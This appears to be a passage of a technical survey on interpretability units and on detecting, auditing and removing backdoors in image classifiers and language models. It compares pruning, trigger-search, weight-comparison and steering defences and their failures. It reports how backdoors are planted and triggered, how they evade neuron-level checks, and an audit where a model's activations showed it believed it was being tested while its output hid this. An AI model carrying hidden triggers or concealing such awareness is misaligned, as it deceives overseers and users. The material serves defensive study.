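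Transcoders had their clearest advantage on two-word phrases, such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of these. For each phrase, they chose the unit that best distinguished it from text with only one of the two words, then looked at the passage that activated that unit most. In Gemma 3 4B, this passage contained the phrase for 75.6% of the chosen transcoder features and for none of the chosen neurons.

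Yet probes on neurons could detect the phrases very well. Shabalin and Piotrowski report an average score of 0.988 for neurons, where the score is the chance that a text with the phrase ranks above one without it. That fits their results for probes on eight neurons, which scored 0.982 to 0.991 depending on the layer. Single neurons scored only 0.85 to 0.89, and a neuron could score 0.75 without detecting the phrase at all. Half of the comparison texts contained only the first word of the phrase and half only the second, so a neuron that fires on every "security" would reach that score.

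A probe on several neurons can compute part of a feature itself, as the probe that finds "farm animal" does by adding the horse and cow neurons. If one neuron outputs 1 for "social" and another outputs 1 for "security", a probe that adds them and sets a threshold of 1.5 will recognise the phrase "social security" perfectly, even if no neuron is dedicated to it.

The 75.6% figure is specific to one family of transcoders. In Qwen 3 4B, the best transcoder reached 21.7%, and a plain TopK version with similar probe scores reached only 2.6%. Neurons did better in a mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, where the passage contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases. These models have many more neurons in each layer, so they can have more specialised ones.

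### Choosing a unit

No unit is best for everything, but the evidence supports a working rule:

| Unit | When to use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron, one sign at a time | middle and late layers, common concepts, strong activations | weaker activations may mean something else |
| Group of neurons | when several neurons share a job, or before removing anything | the search may miss members |
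| Learned feature | early layers, rare phrases, concepts that no neuron isolates | the feature may be an accident of training |
| Direction fitted to labelled examples | detecting or steering one known concept | it can't reveal concepts that nobody labelled |

For all but one of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, neuron features made up at least 40% of the features in traced circuits in the last third of the layers. In the first third, they never made up more than 33%. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues had also found the most mixing in early layers. An analyst can therefore start with neurons in late layers, where a dictionary will often return the same units, but has more reason to train a dictionary for early layers.

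A dictionary is most useful for a concept too narrow to have its own neuron, but it has to be large. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as there are neurons. A layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, has 131,584 neurons, so its transcoder would need more than half a million features. They conclude that transcoders are impractical for such models. Training a second dictionary from a different seed is a good check on a promising feature, because a feature that doesn't recur may not correspond to anything in the network.

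Sometimes a small group of neurons is enough to isolate a concept. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 activate. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons had a much cleaner meaning than the individual neurons. Without training a dictionary, someone who already suspects which neurons are involved could look at where they fire together.

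The choice of units depends on the analyst's purpose. Units used to explain a prediction should preserve the model's predictions, which favours neurons in late layers. Before trying to remove a behaviour, an analyst should look for a group of neurons, since a group can still function without any one of its members. For detecting a known kind of text, labelled examples are usually worth the effort. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen from their descriptions and effects usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but steered models about as well as trained methods did.

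Monitoring a model in use may not require dividing it into parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. This is still an autoencoder, but with text in place of the list of features. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions exposed cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't directly require the text to be true, and the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

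Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities accordingly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a similar change at Google DeepMind. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text as a basis for monitoring its models, but Lindsey cautions that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

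## Can a backdoor be found by checking neurons one at a time?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, a car's vision system might mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign only when the stop sign has a particular sticker on it. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding training examples that contain the trigger and have a wrong label. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it, because the model works normally on inputs without the trigger and the tester doesn't know what the trigger looks like.

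Many organisations use models that someone else trained, so researchers have tried to find and remove backdoors by examining the trained network. They developed most of their methods on image classifiers with convolutional layers. Each channel in such a layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, and researchers count each channel as one neuron. If a backdoor depends on a few neurons that do little else, checking neurons one at a time should find it. This works for some simple triggers in small classifiers, but it often fails for other triggers and for larger models.

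### Four assumptions about where the backdoor is

The earliest of the main defences looks for quiet neurons. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reasoned that a network must have spare capacity if it can learn a backdoor without getting worse at its real task. They therefore expected the backdoor to use neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs. Their defence has four steps:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
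2. Remove the neurons one after another, starting with the quietest.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean inputs has fallen by a set amount, such as 4%.
4. Fine-tune the network, which means retraining it briefly on clean data.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model makes the mistake the attacker wants. Pruning alone lowered this rate from 99% to 0% for a face recogniser with sunglasses as the trigger, from 77% to 13% for a speech recogniser with a noise pattern, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic sign detector with a sticky note. Removing the first neurons changed nothing, because no input activated them. Removing the next ones weakened the backdoor. Accuracy on clean inputs started to fall only after that.

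However, attack success fell sharply only after the defence had removed 68–82% of the layer's neurons, so the backdoor neurons were not the least active ones. The classifiers could lose that many neurons because they were much larger than their tasks required, which is partly why the defence worked.

ABS (2019) assumes that a single neuron can set off the backdoor. *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that ABS picks out suspicious neurons from their activations on clean images and then stimulates them. The test sets one neuron to a range of values, keeps the others unchanged, and checks whether one output jumps. If changing a neuron can make the model classify images of every kind as "speed limit", that neuron probably belongs to a backdoor.

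This test has trouble with a backdoor that needs several neurons. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the score for "speed limit", and the score has to rise by 8 to become the highest. No single neuron can raise it that much within its normal range. Driving one of them to eight times its normal activation would work, but doing the same to an ordinary speed limit neuron might work too, so the test could flag neurons that aren't part of the backdoor.

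Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, describe two later defences that focus on weights. ANP (2021) uses deliberately harmful perturbations to find backdoor neurons, and CLP (2022) removes channels with a high spectral norm.

ANP assumes that backdoor neurons are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. It gives each neuron a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the neuron's output. It then alternates between finding the small weight changes that cause the most errors on clean images and adjusting the masks to limit those errors without losing normal accuracy. After many rounds, ANP removes the neurons whose masks have fallen below a threshold.

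CLP assumes that a backdoor leaves some channels with unusually strong weights, which would help a small trigger outweigh the rest of the image. It measures this strength by the spectral norm, the most that a channel's weights can stretch an input. If the norms in a layer average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a channel with a norm of 2 is five standard deviations above average, and CLP would remove it. The calculation doesn't require any images.

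### A shift too small to see in one neuron

Each of these defences relies on individual neurons standing out in some way. Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020) object in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* that many neurons may each carry a small part of the trigger's effect, which would make outliers almost impossible to find.

Suppose a trigger raises the activation of each of 100 neurons by 0.1. On clean images, each neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the shift in any one neuron is only 0.2 standard deviations. The sum of all 100 activations shifts by 10. If the neurons vary independently, the variance of the sum is 100 × 0.25 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5 and the shift is 2 standard deviations.

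Even weak correlation makes this test unreliable. If every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1, each of the 9,900 ordered pairs adds 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 to the variance, bringing the total to 272.5. The standard deviation is then 16.5, so the same shift of 10 is only 0.6 standard deviations.

But correlation can also make a backdoor easier to detect. Suppose the trigger raises 50 of the neurons and lowers the other 50. The plain sum doesn't change, but subtracting the second group's sum from the first's still gives a shift of 10. The subtraction also removes the variation the two groups share, so the variance falls to 22.5 and the shift is 2.1 standard deviations, slightly more than with independent neurons.

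The last column below gives the share of images that each test would classify correctly if half of them had the trigger and the activations followed a bell curve:

| Test | Shift | Standard deviation | Shift in standard deviations | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 54% |
| Sum, independent neurons | 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 84% |
| Sum, correlation of 0.1 | 10 | 16.5 | 0.6 | 62% |
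| Half up, half down: plain sum | 0 | 16.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Half up, half down: difference | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 85% |

If μ is the list of shifts and Σ is the covariance matrix of the neurons, the best weighted sum shifts by √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) standard deviations. The network's next layer also computes weighted sums, so it can respond to a pattern that can't be seen in any single neuron. To use the same sum, a defender has to know which neurons rise and which fall, and there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which 50 of 100 neurons rise.

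Triggered images would make the problem much easier. With 1,000 of them, a single neuron's average activation would have a standard error of about 0.016, so a shift of 0.1 would be more than six standard errors. But someone inspecting a downloaded model usually has only clean images, and sometimes has no images at all.

### How the defences compare

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, compared 16 defences against eight attacks. They concluded that newer pruning methods rarely did consistently better than Fine-Pruning, according to their next paper, *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025). That paper covers 288 cases, which combine eight attacks, four convolutional architectures, three datasets and three rates of poisoned training data. The defender had 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. The table gives the median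 results in that order:

| Defence | Attack success left (%) | Clean accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 29.5, 6.0, 12.4 | 3.2, 6.2, 0.4 |
| ANP | 51.4, 25.2, 16.7 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| AWN | 79.0, 74.7, 66.5 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.4 |
| RNP | 71.1, 80.6, 80.6 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| IMS | 5.6, 4.7, 4.2 | 17.3, 9.8, 6.5 |
| FT-SAM | 4.6, 4.8, 3.3 | 19.0, 3.6, 0.0 |

AWN and RNP are later pruning methods that, like ANP, learn masks. They barely reduced accuracy, but they usually left the backdoor working. Dunnett and colleagues propose another pruning method, IMS. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network instead of removing neurons. With 100 clean images per class, FT-SAM lowered attack success more than every pruning method did and matched the best of them on accuracy.

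Stopping the attack doesn't always restore the right answer. A model might no longer mistake a stop sign with the sticker for a speed limit sign, but still mistake it for something else. So Dunnett and colleagues also measured how far accuracy on triggered images fell short of full recovery. With 100 clean images per class, the median shortfall was 57% for ANP, 37% for Fine-Pruning, 21% for IMS and 16% for FT-SAM.

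The type of trigger makes a large difference. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) tested Fine-Pruning and two other methods that rely on retraining, and counted a method as successful if it cut the attack success rate to 5% or less. All three succeeded in every one of the 11 repetitions against BadNets, an attack whose trigger is a small patch. They succeeded in only one of 69 attempts against four other attacks, including one that blends a pattern into the whole image.

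Most of the evidence for these defences also comes from small classifiers. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers in *SoK* and found that over 73% of the defences had results on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. When Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences themselves, only one both stopped the attacks and kept accuracy high on ImageNet-1K. That defence works on the training data before training starts, so it can't help someone who has only the finished model. The 16 did not include Fine-Pruning, ABS, ANP or CLP.

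Pruning did badly on object detectors, which have to locate objects as well as name them. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), Fine-Pruning brought attack success below 50% on three detectors only at pruning thresholds above 50–70%, by which point the detectors had largely stopped working. For attacks that make objects disappear, more pruning increased the success rate, probably because a broken detector also misses objects, which looks the same as a successful attack.

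Yang and colleagues tested Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, two vision-language models that answer questions about images and caption them. Both models have billions of parameters, but the backdoor was confined to the adapter, a small module that connects the image encoder to the language model. On Qwen3-VL, all six attacks still succeeded more than 93% of the time after ANP or CLP was applied. Fine-Pruning gave inconsistent results. When LLaVA was captioning images, Fine-Pruning cut the success rate of the BadNets attack to 0.6%, but an attack using a blended trigger still succeeded 87% of the time.

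ANP sometimes ruined the model. In one test on LLaVA, it lowered attack success to 0.2%, but the model's score on ordinary questions fell from 66 to 18. In another, the score fell from 70 to 0.1 while the attack still succeeded 99% of the time, so a loss of accuracy doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. The researchers had to adapt these defences from image classifiers, and versions designed for models like LLaVA might do better.

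### When the backdoor and the task share neurons

Most pruning methods sort neurons into those that serve the task and those that serve the backdoor. IMS allows for a third group that serves both. It learns which neurons belong to this group, leaves them unmasked, and applies a mask and its opposite to the rest. The model should do its task without the backdoor under the mask, and keep the backdoor but fail at the task under the opposite mask.

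IMS has no triggered images to test this with, so it makes substitutes by searching for changes to clean images that cause the same mistake in the full model and under the opposite mask. Because that mask has removed neurons important only for the task, the mistake is likely to come from the backdoor. IMS then adjusts the masks until the model gives the right answers on the altered images.

This worked much better than the other pruning methods, but the median loss of clean accuracy was 6.5% even with 100 images per class. Some loss would be expected if the neurons IMS removed also helped with the task. In a small test on ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, Dunnett and colleagues applied the masks to coordinates of the model's internal vectors instead of to channels. Attack success stayed below 7% for two attacks but was still 67–73% for a third, whose trigger differs for each image.

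A defence can also damage a model that has no backdoor, so lost accuracy alone doesn't prove that neurons are shared. To measure this damage, Xu and colleagues trained a clean twin of each backdoored model in the same way and with the same random seed, but with at most ten poisoned images, too few for the backdoor to take hold. They then ran the same defence on both.

For the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, ANP lowered the accuracy of the backdoored models by about 6.5 percentage points and that of their twins, which had no backdoor, by 2.5 points. Over a third of the backdoored models' drop would therefore have happened even without a backdoor to remove. The other 4 points may not all come from removing the backdoor either, since the backdoored models started about 2 points less accurate than their twins.

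The benchmark also gives ANP an unrealistic advantage by using whichever pruning threshold works best against the attack. A real defender can't find that threshold without the trigger. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that doesn't need the trigger, ANP lowered the clean twins' accuracy by 6.4 points instead of 2.5. Someone who runs ANP as a precaution on a harmless model could lose that much accuracy with no benefit.

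Yang and colleagues have more direct evidence of sharing. An attacker who fine-tunes a public model changes its weights by ΔW. They found the main directions in input space along which ΔW acts and compared them with those from harmless fine-tuning. Most were within 30 degrees of a direction in the harmless update, but one was consistently more than 70 degrees away. Removing this unusual direction cut attack success to about zero. The attack also seldom worked when they kept only this direction, so the backdoor depended on the directions that served the task as well.

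Such a direction need not line up with any neuron. If it has a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 neurons, its length is 1, and each neuron accounts for 1% of the squared length. Pruning any one of them would leave 99% of it in place. The defence that Yang and colleagues propose, OrthoPurify, instead removes the whole direction at once:

*W*_new = *W* − Δ*W* *D* *D*ᵀ

Here *W* holds the suspect weights and the columns of *D* are the unusual directions. To find them, the defender fine-tunes the original public model for a few steps on as few as 64 clean examples, then compares this update with the one that produced the suspect model. Directions that differ by more than 50 degrees go into *D*. In the main tests, the method reduced attack success to 0% for all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. Performance on clean inputs usually stayed about the same or improved, although one score fell from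 70 to 61. The method requires a clean version of the model from before the fine-tuning, so it can't be used on a model that was poisoned from the start.

How much benign and backdoor knowledge overlap may depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) proposes that a transformer keeps the two apart when the attacker fine-tunes a clean pretrained model. Its defence reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack to about 1% or less on vision transformers of three sizes. The experiment in which Yang and colleagues kept only the unusual direction suggests that the separation is incomplete, at least in vision-language models. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports a backdoor in language models that was at least as widely distributed as general capability.

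### Looking at many neurons together

One way to go beyond single neurons is to follow a backdoor from layer to layer. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CatchBackdoor*, score each neuron by the gradient of the model's error with respect to that neuron's activation. The highest-scoring neurons in each layer, together with the connections between them, form a path. The method then has three steps:

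1. Start from a clean image or random noise and repeatedly alter it to strengthen the neurons on its path.
2. Use the gradient of the final path to calculate a change to the pixels, and add this change to the image.
3. Repeat this for many images, and flag the model if more than half of the altered images get the same label.

In a backdoored model, different starting images should lead to the same path. Jin and colleagues checked this on a small digit classifier by measuring the overlap between the discovered path and the real backdoor path, calculated as the number of neurons in both paths divided by the number in either. The overlap rose to about 0.6 after 35 rounds, even when the search started from random noise. But the method selects the strongest neurons in each layer, so it could miss a backdoor spread evenly over a whole layer. It also assumes only one trigger and one target label.

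Path analysis has also found a backdoor in a model that used tables of network traffic. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) grouped the model's predictions by how much each input feature contributed to them. One group relied on a fixed value in each of two features, and these values were the trigger. Removing the relevant weights disabled the backdoor with little change in accuracy. A fixed value in a table is probably much easier to spot than a faint pattern in an image.

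Hossain and Oates (2024), in *TEN-GUARD*, compare whole models instead of looking for suspicious neurons in one. They show the same kinds of images to many models, some of which they know to have backdoors, and record the activations in the final layer. A random projection turns these into tables of the same size for every model. They stack the tables into a tensor, an array with more than two dimensions. Tensor decomposition describes all the tables using a common set of patterns, with different strengths for each model. They flag a new model if its pattern correlates significantly with that of a known backdoored model.

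The best version of the tensor method was right for 92% of models trained on MNIST, 88% of those trained on CIFAR-10, and about 83–87% of the larger models in TrojAI, a US government competition. In the same comparison, ABS was right for 82%, 83% and 73–76%, respectively. The gap is meaningful but uncertain, since some test sets contained only 50 models. K-Arm, a method that searches for triggers, did almost as well as the tensor method. Tensor decomposition also needs a collection of models already labelled as clean or backdoored, and Harikumar and colleagues doubt that any such collection can cover every kind of trigger.

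Trigger reconstruction can look for a backdoor without identifying which neurons matter. For each label in turn, Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest change to the input that makes a model assign any image to that label. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the change is probably a trigger. The search works through the whole network, so the number of neurons the backdoor uses doesn't matter.

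Searching label by label is slow, so Harikumar and colleagues look for a patch that makes the model's predictions for all images as similar as possible, whatever the label. They then measure how varied the predicted labels are by the entropy −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of images that get each label. With ten labels, evenly spread predictions have an entropy of 3.32. If a trigger works on at least 99% of images, the entropy is at most about 0.11. This test perfectly separated 50 clean models from 50 backdoored ones on each of two datasets. However, the classifiers had only four layers, and the triggers were square patches at most eight pixels wide.

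*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) skips the reconstruction and examines heatmaps of how strongly each pixel affects each label. It took less than a tenth of the time Neural Cleanse did. Fu and colleagues use no images. They treat the last few layers as a single unit and generate an artificial input to it for each label. They then check whether the network assigns slightly too much probability to one label even on inputs generated for the others, as it should if a backdoor favours that label.

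Searches for triggers can raise false alarms. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse flagged 16 of the 50 clean twins. Suppose a detector with the same false alarm rate scanned 1,000 downloaded models, ten of which had backdoors, and caught all ten. It would also flag about 317 clean models, so only one alarm in 33 would be real. The rate comes from one small architecture and may be lower elsewhere, but even a 5% rate would produce about five false alarms for every real one.

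Attackers who know which defence a user will run can design around it, yet Abad and colleagues found that developers had considered such attackers at all for only about 58% of the defences reviewed. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are also some backdoors that no efficient test can detect, a theoretical limit that *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends to modern networks.

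## Can a language model be audited through its neurons?

Auditing a model means looking for behaviour that its users would object to and that ordinary tests may miss. The pruning defences for image classifiers looked for neurons that were unusually quiet, sensitive or strong, regardless of what they represented. An auditor of a language model can also use descriptions of its neurons. The auditor may also be able to compare the model with the original, because a downloaded model is often an altered version of a well-known public one.

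### Detecting and steering without training

Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons in open-weight models are useful for safety work. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated each one most, its automated description, and the words its output vector promotes. The method needs no labelled examples or trained dictionary.

The neurons' activations generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than trained classifiers, which can combine neurons to correct the mistakes of individual ones. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 on any text about poisoning and another outputs 1 on crime fiction. The first neuron alone would flag a detective novel about poisoning. A classifier can subtract the second output from the first, which gives 1 for a real request about poisons and 0 for the novel.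 Neurons are more useful when nobody has collected examples to train a classifier on, for instance because a type of misuse is new.

Steering a model means adding a vector to its residual stream to change its behavior. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the model itself activates in certain contexts, and neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

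The *Neuron Persona Library* is a much larger experiment of this kind. It records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" while each neuron was pushed up and then down. In 34,220 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron in layer 7 made it say it was a smallpox virus.

This doesn't mean that Qwen3-8B has thousands of hidden personas. The first push on each neuron was 1.25 times the typical length of the stream, and the researchers tried weaker pushes only if the reply was incoherent. A neuron may never have such a large effect in normal use. The experiment used only one prompt and tested what each neuron adds, not when it fires. When the researchers reran 580 clear personas with the prompts batched differently, 536 appeared again.

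### Comparing a model with its original

Finetuning starts from a copy of the original model, so neuron 500 in layer 20 of the finetuned model corresponds to neuron 500 in layer 20 of the original. An auditor can compare the two directly. With separately trained networks, the auditor would first have to work out which neurons correspond.

Shone and Dunlap made this comparison on models that researchers had deliberately given a problem. The problem was a backdoor, emergent misalignment (training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly more generally), or subliminal learning (a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text seems unrelated to the trait). Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap also built methods that find these behaviours from the weights. They conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons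 learned in pretraining. If so, an auditor can use neuron descriptions written for the original model to interpret what changed in the finetuned one.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) measured how often a related method works. Bulut finetuned copies of Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, to write code, and gave some of them a backdoor that made the code send its web requests to a different host. A script then compared each copy's weights with the original's and produced one page listing the words that the changes affected most. The script looked at the main directions of change in each layer and at the 32 neurons per layer whose output vectors had changed most. A language model read the page and a short brief on what the finetuning was supposed to do.

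The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in all 40. It flagged only 7 of 320 clean models. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the lines that showed the new host, but still flagged 41 when Bulut instead removed the same number of other lines. It flagged only one when the brief listed the new host as intended. An auditor needs to be told what the owner intended, because weights can show that a model sends requests to a new address, but not whether its owner asked for that.

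The language model may not have been essential, since a short rule-based script that read the same page did about as well. The same language model caught 46 of the 47 backdoors when it compared the two models' outputs on six example tasks, without using the trigger. The difference from the 40 caught by studying the weights wasn't statistically significant, but running the models worked at least as well.

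### Forgotten or only hidden?

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning. They usually check the result with a test such as WMDP-cyber, a set of questions about cybersecurity. But a low score can mean either that the knowledge is gone or that something stops the model from using it.

Suppose a model knows the answers to a set of four-option questions about cybersecurity and scores the right option 3 logits above the others. Unlearning creates a neuron that fires on questions about this topic and adds 8 logits to the score of option A. The model now always answers A, so its accuracy falls to 25%, the same as guessing. If an auditor ablates the neuron, the model answers every question correctly again, whereas accuracy would stay at about 25% if training had erased the facts.

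Shone and Dunlap examined public models modified by several families of unlearning methods. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. When unlearning generalises, they compare its mechanism to a backdoor, because the model behaves differently when it detects a certain kind of input, although in this case developers want the change.

Checking whether a model has lost knowledge or is suppressing it is one of the better uses of neuron-level analysis, because the test score alone can't distinguish the two cases. An auditor can test for suppression by ablating a few neurons. If this restores the right answers, the knowledge must still be in the model. If it doesn't, the knowledge may be gone, or other neurons may still be suppressing it.

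### A few altered neurons

The Microsoft paper *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) showed that a backdoor in a language model can occupy fewer than ten neurons. Such a small change may hardly affect the model's benchmark scores, but it can leave unusual weights.

The researchers tested whether an auditor could find the changes without the original model for comparison, using 114 altered models and 103 unaltered ones. First, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 up to two hours to inspect each model's weights and run it. Astra flagged 83 of the altered models and only one of the unaltered ones. But it never declared a model clean, and it reached no decision on the other 102 unaltered models. Opus cleared 96 of the unaltered models and flagged two, but it caught only 64 of the altered ones and declared 47 clean.

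An AI agent also built a detector that needs much less computation. It computes five measures of the weights in one layer and combines them into a probability that someone has altered the model. On 66 models held out of its training data, the detector flagged 32 of 35 altered models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 unaltered models (9.7%).

Two of the five measures detect neurons whose weight vectors are unusually long or short. Used alone, these also caught 32 of the altered models, but they flagged ten of the 31 unaltered models. Some false alarms are expected because every large layer has outliers. If the weight-vector lengths in an unaltered layer of 12,000 neurons followed a bell curve, the longest would typically be nearly four standard deviations above average.

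The other three measures are based on knowledge of how the attack works. They reduced the false alarms from ten to three, so much of the detector's accuracy depends on that knowledge. The test models also closely resembled the training models, because all 114 altered models were variants of the same three originals. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the detector on other kinds of alteration.

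### How many alarms are true?

The share of the detector's alarms that are true depends on how common altered models are, as with scans for backdoored image classifiers. If 100 of 1,000 models are altered, the detector should flag about 91 of them and about 87 of the other 900, so about half of its alarms will be true. If only 10 of 10,000 models are altered, it should flag about nine of them and about 967 of the other 9,990, so only about 1% of its alarms will be true.

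In general, if a share π of models is altered, and a detector flags a share *T* of the altered models and a share *F* of the others, the share of alarms that are true is

π*T* / (π*T* + (1 − π)*F*).

When altered models are rare, reducing false alarms matters much more than catching the last few altered models. If one model in 1,000 is altered, catching every altered model instead of 91.4% of them would leave the share of alarms that are correct at about 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 9.7% to 1% would raise that share to about 8%.

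The same formula gives the following results for the other methods:

| Method | Altered models flagged | Others flagged | True alarms if 1 in 10 is altered | True alarms if 1 in 1,000 is altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector from Zeng and colleagues | 91.4% | 9.7% | 51% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 89% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 76% | 3% |
| Bulut's one-page summary | 85.1% | 2.2% | 81% | 4% |

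Bulut's figures come from a different kind of model and backdoor, so they don't show that one method is better than another. All the false-alarm rates are also uncertain. With three false alarms among 31 models, the detector's true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 26%. If one model in ten is altered, between 28% and 83% of its alarms would then be correct.

One solution is to screen every model with the cheap detector and have a language model audit only the models the detector flags. With ten altered models among 10,000, this would require about 976 audits. If the two methods made independent mistakes, Astra would flag about seven altered models and nine others, so over 40% of the final alarms would be correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because the detector uses some of the clues that language models found useful, and the same unusual but harmless models may mislead both.

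Harmless models can also look suspicious because their training settings differ. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a detector that caught every backdoor in the study and seemed to have no false alarms, but the false-alarm rate came only from models trained with the same settings. The detector flagged two of six other clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoor in that test. The threshold for one of the three model families was still based on a single clean model.

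### Behaviour spread over many neurons

A backdoor in fewer than ten neurons is a favourable case for neuron-level analysis. Suppose ordinary finetuning moves each neuron's weights by a distance of about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between neurons, and an attacker adds a change with a total squared length of 700. If seven neurons share this change equally, each moves by an extra 10 and is easy to spot. If 7,000 neurons share it, each moves by an extra 0.32. If that extra movement is perpendicular to the ordinary change, a typical neuron moves a total of √(1 + 0.1), or about 1.05, which is a quarter of a standard deviation above the average.

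Removing such a behaviour is also harder. Suppose it depends on a direction with a weight of 0.05 on each of 400 neurons, in a layer of 12,288. Zeroing the 400 neurons removes the behaviour, but also removes an average of 3.3% of the squared length of any unrelated feature with a random direction. Removing only the one direction would remove about 0.008%, or 400 times less. But real features that often occur together tend to share neurons, so zeroing the neurons would probably do most damage to abilities related to the unwanted behaviour.

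Gong, Lai and Song (2025), in *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions*, used sparse autoencoders to find features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, then counted how many distinct features each neuron was strongly connected to. Steering a model with one feature also made words associated with an unrelated feature more likely, and the effect was stronger when the two features' directions overlapped more. Changing the activation of a neuron connected to many features shifted the output more than changing that of a neuron connected to few.

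The neurons connected to more than 500 features were an exception, because boosting them had a strong effect but switching them off had a much weaker one. Other neurons may have compensated for the loss, in which case an auditor who only ablated neurons would underestimate the highly connected ones. By the same count, fewer than 5% of the neurons in a layer were polysemantic on average, but the count ignored weak connections. Gong, Lai and Song did not measure how many of the neurons behind a safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, also serve ordinary tasks. That overlap would largely determine how much ability a model loses when someone removes the behaviour by zeroing neurons.

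Steering along a single direction should do less damage than zeroing hundreds of neurons, but only if the auditor knows which direction to use. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, whose makers have removed the direction that leads to refusals. Someone could add a backdoor while removing that direction, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face has over 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names.

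The steering direction came from a probe built with six questions from *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a post by Anthropic. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. None of the steering interventions tested could switch off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models.

A probe can succeed with information that the model doesn't use, so a direction that detects a backdoor may not help control it. Harabor and colleagues had more success with a direction built from the trigger itself, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger.

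They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A multiple-choice answer can be a single token, while a written answer may need hundreds. If steering gives each token a 1% chance of going badly wrong, a one-token answer has a 99% chance of avoiding such an error, but a 200-token answer has only a 13% chance.

Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the auditor knows the bad behaviour and wants to find what triggers it. They looked only for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", not arbitrary strings. They trained vectors to produce the behaviour, then compared these with sparse autoencoder features to work out the trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

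### Why a clean audit proves less than an alarm

An auditor can usually test a suspicious finding. If a few neurons seem to make the model hide knowledge or redirect web requests, the auditor can ablate them and see whether the behaviour changes. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may be harmless or the auditor may have looked in the wrong place.

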